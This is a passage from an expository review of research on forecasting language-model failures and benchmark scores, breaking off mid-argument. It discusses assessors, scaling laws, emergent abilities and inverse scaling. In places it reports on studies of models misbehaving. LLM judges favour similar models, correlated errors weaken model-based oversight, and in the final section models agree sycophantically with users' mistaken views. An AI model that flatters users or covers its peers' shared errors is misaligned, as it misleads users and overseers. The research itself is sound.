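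Zhou and colleagues attribute ADeLe's own decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the training data. The twenty benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and few items are hard enough to challenge the best models. They expect that with broader data, results on new benchmarks will match those on familiar ones, but they have not yet shown this.

### Which models are easier to predict

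The ADeLe assessor's results differ considerably between models.

| Model | Right answers, % | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 (base) | 10 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Davinci-002 (base) | 16 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
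| GPT-4o | 71 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 35 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B (reasoning) | 70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Larger Llama models were easier to predict in all three tests. The Qwen models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, became more predictable with size on familiar tasks but not on new benchmarks.

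The study offers little evidence on instruction tuning. Its only base models are Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, and the sample includes no tuned version of either. (One passage calls them instruction-tuned, but the list of models and the discussion of results do not.) They often repeated the prompt instead of answering it, which the researchers suggest made their successes harder to predict. However, the small tuned Llama was about equally hard to predict. Low ability may therefore explain the base models' results just as well as the lack of tuning does, since an assessor can learn little about a weak model from a test with few easy items.

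Reasoning models were harder to predict than other models of similar accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-405B both got about 70% of the items right, but the AUROC for Qwen was lower by 0.04 on familiar tasks and by 0.13 on new benchmarks. A shortage of very hard items can't fully explain this, because the two models failed about equally often. Chance may contribute, since the researchers sampled the reasoning models' answers partly at random and used a temperature of zero for the others. But random sampling would also have lowered the AUROC on familiar tasks, so it doesn't explain why the gap is wider on new benchmarks.

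Predictions for o1 remained well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an error of 1.5 points, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4o. They would therefore forecast how many of 1,000 answers will be wrong more accurately for o1, but would be more helpful in choosing which answers to check for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o ranked first, but it also rated the demands, helped grade the answers, and helped decide which items to keep. The grading filter removed items whose GPT-4o answers were hard to grade, but not items whose answers from other models were. These choices may have made GPT-4o look more predictable than it is.

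### Sorting easy subjects from hard ones

An assessor's predictions, like models' ratings of their own effort, can score well just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 history questions right and 45% of 500 chemistry questions. An assessor that predicts 95% for every history question and 45% for every chemistry question is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80, but its AUROC within either subject is only 0.5.

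ADeLe's 63 tasks differ widely in difficulty, so a good deal of its predictive success may come from sorting easy tasks from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues trained a version that used only an item's atypicality, volume and unguessability, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the full version. Much of the prediction could therefore come from fairly superficial differences, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and allows a lucky guess. These three features aren't essential, though, since the other 16 reached 0.83 and 0.73 without them. A tester could measure how much of the result is sorting by computing the AUROC separately within each task.

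A subject label may also be less informative than it seems. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four language models on rows from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. The models had to predict one column from the others without seeing any solved examples. Varying the column produced 316 tasks. Because people with identical records can have different outcomes, the researchers measured success by how well a model ranked the rows, again using AUROC.

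GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC was 0.72, but its results ranged from above 0.9 to below chance, often within the same table. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation, and the rest was between columns of the same table. A bank that finds the model good at predicting customers' incomes therefore has little reason to trust its predictions of their defaults. Some columns are harder for any method, and when the researchers adjusted for this by dividing the model's score by that of a conventional program trained on the data, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%. The model seems to be better at some subjects than others, but a user who cares about absolute accuracy still has to check each task.

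Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to predict failure without knowing the correct answers. Asking a model to rate its own skill from a description of the task worked comparatively poorly. The spread of its predictions was more informative, because a model that can't do a task often gives nearly the same probability for every row. They also used how close each prediction was to 0 or 1 to predict which rows within a task the model would get wrong. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and was highest on tasks the model did well, so this signal was weakest on the tasks where users most needed a warning.

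### When a developer replaces the model

An assessor predicts the errors of one version of a model. On the ADeLe items, GPT-4o gets 71% right and o1 gets 84%. If a company switched from GPT-4o to o1 and kept the old assessor, its forecasts of accuracy would be about 13 points too low on average, even if they had been accurate for GPT-4o. The assessor might also miss changes in which kinds of item fail, since o1 improved more on some abilities than on others.

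Training an ADeLe assessor for a new model takes seconds, but the model must first be run on 16,108 items. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of 6,179 items that yields nearly the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, again with ratings by GPT-4o, to choose small subsets of benchmarks for testing.

Results from older models can reduce the testing a new model needs much further. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) start with the results of many models on many items and select a small reference set of items. They then train one general assessor for all the models, using as inputs the features of an item and a given model's successes and failures on the reference set. The user runs a new model only on the reference set and gives the results to the assessor, which can then predict the model's success on any other item.

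A hundred answers alone would give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model gets 80 of them right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and estimates for particular topics are even less certain. The method works to the extent that the new model resembles older ones, so that success on some reference items implies success on others. ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone, which requires more of its answers but doesn't assume this resemblance. An assessor trained on other models is therefore most at risk of error when a new kind of training changes which abilities go together. For instance, if an assessor were trained only on models that predate reasoning models, its training data would include no small model that is strong in logic but weak in knowledge.

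### Warnings from a reasoning trace

A program can also look for signs of failure while a model writes out its reasoning. Its prediction comes later than an assessor's but still before the model's answer. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested this approach with five open models on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which list conditions on several true-or-false variables. The model must decide whether any combination of values meets all the conditions. For each model, the researchers concentrated on difficulty levels where it succeeded 30% to 90% of the time.

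A simple program labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its function, such as planning, trying out values, checking or backtracking, and measured the pattern of labels. It did not check whether the reasoning was valid. Wrong traces from Llama3-8B were about half as long as right ones from the stronger Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles. They also repeated the same steps more often, and their conclusions began after 77% of the text, compared with 90% for the right traces. Part of the contrast could reflect the two models' writing styles. When the researchers compared Llama3-8B with the larger Llama3-70B, the difference in repetition remained, but the differences in length and checking disappeared.

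The researchers then raised an alarm whenever a trace differed enough from the model's usual pattern in successful traces. They set the threshold on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half. The alarm caught 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, with a median warning of 23 sentences, and 78% of OLMo2-13B's. It caught only 36% of Llama3-70B's, with a median warning of zero sentences.

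The value of these rates depends on false alarms. If a model gets 40 of 100 puzzles wrong and the alarm catches 80% of the errors but also goes off on 30% of the right answers, 18 of its 50 alarms will be false. Any saving in computation is also limited, because the signal rose above chance only near the end of the trace.

The patterns also suggested a remedy for one kind of failure. When a puzzle had no solution, Llama3-70B usually tried out values instead of looking for a contradiction, then claimed to have found a solution. A prompt telling it to split the puzzle into cases and derive contradictions raised its accuracy from 13% to 85%. But every puzzle in this test was unsolvable, so a prompt that just made the model more likely to answer "no solution" would also have raised its accuracy.

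### Failures that models share

If language models tend to fail the same items, one model's record helps to predict another's. The general assessor that draws on older models relies on this. Ren and colleagues found some overlap, with GPT-4o-mini's score on a task accounting for about half of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's. The two models' scores were more closely related to each other than to the conventional program's, so the tasks' inherent difficulty doesn't fully explain the overlap.

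Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

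Looking only at shared errors leaves out the questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. Counting all agreement creates a different problem, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

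Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two unrelated models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ would reach on questions with *m* options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Two models that are each right 95% of the time should agree on about 90%, so 85% agreement would be lower than expected.

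Goel and colleagues found that, by this measure, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a language model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

Errors that models share are easier to predict but harder to catch by comparing two models' answers. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the checker gives the same wrong answer on only about 3% of the model's errors, so the two disagree on the other 97%. If the checker instead fails half of the questions that the model fails, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they disagree on only 70% of the model's errors. The share of all questions on which both give the same wrong answer then rises from 0.3% to 3%.

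The same overlap helps someone building an assessor, because learning that the checker failed an item raises the model's chance of failing it from 10% to 50%. But finding out that the checker failed requires an answer key. A user with a new question sees only that the two models agree, and they may agree because both lack the same fact, such as a definition given elsewhere in a contract.

Similarity between models' internal activity has so far been less useful for prediction. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activity of 14 models and found it more alike on questions most models failed than on questions most got right, except in mathematics. They then trained a simple classifier on one model's activity to predict whether its answer would be correct, and applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9%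 for always guessing the more common outcome.

A second model can still help when it disagrees. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, questions about computer-generated images and then showed them other models' answers. The models corrected between 9 and 35 percentage points more of their wrong answers than when they were just asked again. Five of the ten did not abandon measurably more right answers. When the researchers instead showed the models three invented answers that all agreed, all ten abandoned more right answers than they had after seeing real ones. A panel of models that share an error could therefore both miss it and lead a model that was right to make the same mistake.

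## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

A developer can build an assessor only after training the model whose failures it will predict. Before paying for a large training run, though, the developer can try to forecast the new model's overall score from the results of smaller models. These forecasts have been very accurate for loss on ordinary text, fairly accurate for averages over many tasks, and often inaccurate for single tasks.

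### Power laws for loss

Loss here is the log loss that base models learn to minimize, −ln *q* per token, averaged over a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. If the developer divides the computation *C* well between model size and training data, they found, loss follows a power law:

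$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where *C_c* is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the text. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computation, which is about a million. The law for parameters has a slightly larger exponent, 0.076, so doubling the size of the model lowers the loss by about 5%.

This formula would eventually bring the loss to zero, which is impossible because nobody can be certain how a stranger's sentence will continue. Later fits therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

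$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \ln\big(L(C) - L_\infty\big) = \ln A - \alpha \ln C.$$

The second equation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a forecaster can fit the line to small runs and extend it. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. Subtracting a floor of 2 leaves 1.00, 0.60 and 0.36. Each remainder is 60% of the one before, so the forecast for a fourth run with ten times the computation of the third is 2 + 0.216, or about 2.22. The slope can differ between experimental set-ups, so a line fitted to one developer's models may not hold for another's.

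### Smooth loss and sudden skills

A model's loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a single task barely affects it. If one token in 100,000 were part of the answer to an addition problem, and the model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to nearly zero, its average loss would fall by only about 0.00005. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares predicting performance on one task to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average.

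"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of sudden gains. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. The scores of some Google models that write programs rose from 6% to 13% when the models doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

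Ganguli and colleagues add that a developer may not know about an ability until somebody happens to prompt for it. A forecast covers only the tasks that someone has thought to test.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to forecast both loss and a task score while training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the run began, and without looking at partial results, it very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

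The score was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and this time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI fitted

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln r(C)\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where *r*(*C*) is the pass rate on a problem, meaning the share of attempts that produce working code, and the average runs over a set of problems *P*. To see how this behaves, suppose that all the problems have the same pass rate and that the left-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in computation. A pass rate of 1% then rises to 10%, 32% and 56%. The curve looks abrupt in percentages but is regular in logarithms.

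OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot shows only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems, but it doesn't say by how much. This exception is consistent with the *Nature* study, in which GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

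The method also includes only problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a zero success rate is infinite. OpenAI therefore forecast how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. The forecast doesn't cover skills that the small models lacked entirely.

The average logarithm of the pass rate doesn't determine how many problems a model solves. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems give the same average logarithm as 30% on both, but the ordinary averages are 50% and 30%. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem may occasionally worsen with scale, so the formula describes groups of problems and can't be relied on for each one.

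### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of sudden gains. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one solved example, GPT-3 models did no better than chance, even at the largest size. Their developers suggested that the type of network or its training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different kind. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much computation as the largest GPT-3 model.

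Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If the loss on each token is *L*, the chance of getting that token right is e^−*L*. An answer of *n* tokens that must be entirely right then has a success rate of about

$$\big(e^{-L}\big)^n = e^{-nL},$$

provided that errors on different tokens are independent. Take an answer of 30 tokens.

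| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% |

When a model must get all 30 tokens of an answer right, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts its score from about 4% to 74%, even though nothing abrupt has happened to the model. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 80% accuracy per token has an 88% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then seem to lack the skill altogether. The logarithm of the score is −*nL*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *L* is the loss per token, so it changes as smoothly as the loss. This is a reason to forecast the logarithm of a pass rate, as OpenAI did.

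Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether sudden jumps in scores come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked by hand appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also depends on how many tasks use those metrics. In a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under right-or-wrong scoring and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

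The calculation has limits that the authors partly concede. It assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, and they are not. In the extreme case where a model gets either the whole answer right or every token wrong, 90% accuracy per token means 90% of answers are right, and strict scoring adds no jump. Strict scoring is also often what the user needs, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument gives forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate, but someone who sees only the final scores of small models will still be surprised.

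Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise. They also noted that strict scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on tasks where the model only picks a category.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

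Some later experiments found sudden changes that remained under different metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, at successive stages of training. They measured accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. All three stayed roughly flat until the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value, and then improved. A forecaster whose models are all above that loss would have little to extrapolate from with any of the three metrics.

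Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines small networks that have learned addition and differ only in their random seed. The networks fell into separate clusters even when measured by the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. In such a case, a forecast of the average score can describe a result that no run will produce. For example, if a new model has a 30% chance of scoring 90% and a 70% chance of scoring 5%, its expected score is 30.5%.

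A third possibility is that some tasks need a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which a network processes text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers. The paper presents this as a very strong argument against the view that sudden jumps are a mirage created by the metric. The result does show that a jump need not come from the metric, but the problem is artificial, and the result doesn't show that missing layers caused the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected.

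*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Much of its evidence for other causes comes from sudden changes within a single training run. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Someone planning a larger run has to forecast jumps between finished models of different sizes, which are not quite the same as jumps during training.

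### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated from a model's probabilities, using twelve benchmarks and five families of models with at most 13 billion parameters. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it might write. The tester converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of the listed options, and marks the item right if the correct option has the largest share.

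The researchers measured how closely each quantity followed training computation for each item. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the items had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used only the probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did after they divided that probability by the total for the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Switching to the Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

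Loss on the correct option doesn't determine whether a model answers a multiple-choice item correctly. If a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4, it gets the item right when each wrong option has 0.2, but not when one wrong option has the remaining 0.6. The loss on the correct option is the same in both cases.

A larger model can have a lower loss on the correct option and still wrongly answer an item that a smaller model got right. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.010 and its closest rival 0.008, with the rest spread over other possible text. If a larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.030, loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 3.9, but the answer changes from right to wrong.

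Such changes don't cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them can exceed the correct option's probability, so the effect depends on the item. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as scale increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate them accurately.

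### How accurate the forecasts are

Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures and finds that overall performance follows a fairly smooth S-curve as computation grows. In a later version of the paper, Owen (2024) fitted such curves and tested them on models with ten times more computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a group of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. If the forecast is 60%, an 18-point error means the actual score is 42% or 78%, and for many uses that gap is large enough to determine whether the model is helpful.

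Computation is a poor common scale for models from different developers, because some get more ability from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore used models' scores on familiar benchmarks as the measure of scale. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight tests and looked for the few weighted sums that best reproduce all of them. One such sum, roughly a general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. If *S* stands for a model's three values and *a* for its accuracy on a new task, the method assumes

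$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = w\cdot S + b, \qquad S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

The constants *w* and *b* depend on the task, while θ_*f* and ν_*f* describe how efficiently each model family turns computation into ability.

A straight line in these log-odds can look like a sudden gain in the score. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.5 to the log-odds, a score of 2% rises to 8%, then 29%, 65% and 89%. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. Someone who has seen only the model at 8% and estimates a slope of 1.2 will predict 50% for a model with a hundred times the computation, instead of 65%.

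Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to fit the curves to even weaker models, because too many of the original 47 already had nearly perfect scores. The method often predicted where scores would rise using models that did barely better than chance, and it was much more accurate than extrapolating from computation. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were again accurate.

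This result is narrower than OpenAI's forecast because the first equation requires the new model's scores on the familiar tests, so the model must already exist. The equation is useful when the new task is expensive to run. For a model nobody has trained, the forecaster must first estimate *S* from computation, which adds another source of error and requires several models from the same family.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic overall. They reanalysed existing data on the relation between pretraining loss and task scores, and found a close fit to a straight line, after a suitable transformation, only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other cases may still be predictable to someone who knows the shape of the curve, but a forecaster who has only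 a few small models usually doesn't know it.

One such change is the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded closely to ability across model sizes and architectures, as long as the original training data stayed the same. Companies usually change the data between generations, so a line fitted to last year's models may predict new models' scores poorly for a reason unrelated to scale.

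*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get more information out of weak models by replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from many past training runs. The network predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. These errors aren't comparable with Owen's 18 points, because predicting a model's scores from its own earlier scores is easier than predicting the scores of a model with ten times the computation from other models.

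*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) studies tasks on which every small model scores zero. The researchers give the models varying amounts of help, and accuracy rises smoothly as help increases, even in models that fail without it. They fit one formula to accuracy as a function of both computation and help, then set help to zero to predict a larger model's unaided score. In their example, a curve fitted only to unaided scores overshot. The method assumes that help and scale combine in a regular way. It could fail on problems where the hard part is finding the first step, if the hints always supply that step.

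### How tuning shifts the curve

Most of this evidence, including the laws for loss, the 2024 analysis of multiple-choice tests, and Ruan and colleagues' main experiments, comes from base models. Lourie and colleagues also start from pretraining loss. None of the forecasts up to Ruan and colleagues' September 2024 check includes a reasoning model, because OpenAI released its first, o1, later that month.

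Tuning may leave a score almost unchanged. OpenAI found that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after tuning with human feedback. An accurate forecast of the base model's exam scores would therefore have been accurate for the tuned model too, but it would not have predicted the tenfold rise in calibration error.

Instruction tuning can also help large models and harm small ones. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on many tasks phrased as instructions lowered performance in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it only at around 100 billion. A forecaster who tested only small models would have advised against the method. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design, so the method does not always require a model that large.

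Ruan and colleagues handled such changes by fitting a separate curve for each technique. On GSM8K, they compared direct answers, answers after written reasoning, and a vote among five reasoned answers. For all three, curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the scores of stronger ones. Written reasoning made the curve much steeper, while voting added less as models improved. A change in steepness matters more the further one extrapolates. If a small model scores 10% with either of two techniques, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer with the first technique and 1.5 with the second, a model with a hundred times the computation will score 45% with the first and 69% with the second.

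The same team applied its method to instruction-tuned models working as agents. It held out the best 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores from the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. Training for reasoning could disturb the method more than ordinary tuning does. In the ADeLe profiles, reasoning models were stronger in logic and mathematics, while knowledge still depended mostly on size, so the old weighted sums may no longer describe how scores on different tests correlate.

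Forecasters often don't know how much computation was used to train a commercial agent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) instead uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies, and then uses the rating to predict its score on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench. It gives one curve for agents with little optimization and another for the best publicly reported results, which come from agents with better prompts and tools. The same model can score quite differently depending on its prompts and tools, so a forecast has to specify how much work someone will put into them.

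### Equal scores with different errors

Even a perfect forecast of an 80% score does not show which items the model will fail, because models A and B from the earlier example both match that forecast.

Even the exact loss on every correct answer might not show which questions a model will get wrong. For example, suppose two models, M and N, take a test of 100 four-option questions, with 20 on chemistry, 20 on law and 60 on other subjects. Both models give the correct option a probability of 0.4 on the chemistry and law questions and 0.9 on the rest. In law, M spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, but in chemistry it puts all of it on one wrong option. N does the reverse. If each model picks its most probable option, both score 80, but M gets the chemistry questions wrong and N gets the law questions wrong.

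| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on correct options | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Other questions right, of 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Law questions right, of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Chemistry questions right, of 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total score | 80 | 80 |

The two models have the same loss on every question and the same total score, but they have no errors in common. A forecaster who correctly predicted both figures could tell a law firm that the model would get 20 answers wrong on this test, but not whether those errors would be on legal questions. The firm would need the finished model's results for individual questions or subjects to find that out.

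## Kinds of error that shrink, persist or grow in newer models

Forecasters may be able to predict which kinds of error a new model will make less often, even if they can't predict which questions it will fail. Simple failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, have mostly faded in newer models. Agreement with mistaken users has not declined steadily, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks.

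### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It produced 11 datasets, all tested under a standard protocol. Ian McKenzie, its main organizer, summarized the results in a keynote abstract in the workshop proceedings *SCALE-LLM 2024*. From these datasets and other published cases, his team identified four possible causes of worsening performance. The examples in the table are illustrations, not contest entries.

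| Possible cause | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Repeating memorized text instead of following the prompt | Told to end "All that glitters is not" with "silver", the model writes "gold" |
| Imitating bad patterns in the training text | The model repeats a fallacy that is common in online arguments |
| Doing an easier task that resembles the real one | Asked which animal is not a mammal, the model picks a mammal |
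| Following solved examples that are correct but misleading | The longer option is right in every solved example, so the model picks the longer one |

Any of these could get worse with scale, since a larger model memorizes more text and picks up patterns more readily. But McKenzie reports that the contest's tasks helped researchers discover U-shaped trends, in which performance falls and then rises with scale, and inverted-U trends, in which it rises and then falls.

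The third cause suggests how a U-shape might arise. Suppose each question has two options, and a model that does the easier task always picks the wrong one. Small models can't do either task, so they guess.

| Model | Does the real task, % | Does the easier task, % | Guesses, % | Right answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Medium | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Large | 5 | 75 | 20 | 15 |
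| Very large | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 |

Someone who had tested only the first three models would expect the fourth to get almost everything wrong. McKenzie concludes that scaling laws predict the behaviour of larger models less reliably than people had thought. The inverted trend is more dangerous for users, because results from small models would be reassuring.

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of item. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, also in *SCALE-LLM 2024*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues invented ten systems of increasing size and a test with two groups of items, with faster improvement on one group than the other. Suppose, in a similar case, that three successive models get 30%, 60% and 90% of the first group right and 10%, 15% and 20% of the second. If the groups are equally large, the averages are 20%, 37.5% and 55%, and a straight line predicts 72.5% for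 the next model. But the first group can't go above 100%, so if the second reaches 25%, the average will be at most 62.5%. In the paper's invented data, a small neural network given each item's group extrapolated correctly from the seven smallest systems to the other three. Real tests rarely divide so neatly, and Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that finding the groups is the hard part.

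### Agreement with the user

Language models sometimes endorse a user's view even when it is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. The usual explanation is that people like replies that agree with them, so training on human preferences rewards agreement. But early measurements conflicted, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human preferences neither added to this nor removed it. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM found that agreement grew with scale in the larger base models and that instruction tuning raised it further. The same year, a writer known as nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no agreement in the base models and clear agreement only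 in the later instruction-tuned ones.

Yao and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the practice of counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how much the user's claim influences the model, and also on how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the influence separately:

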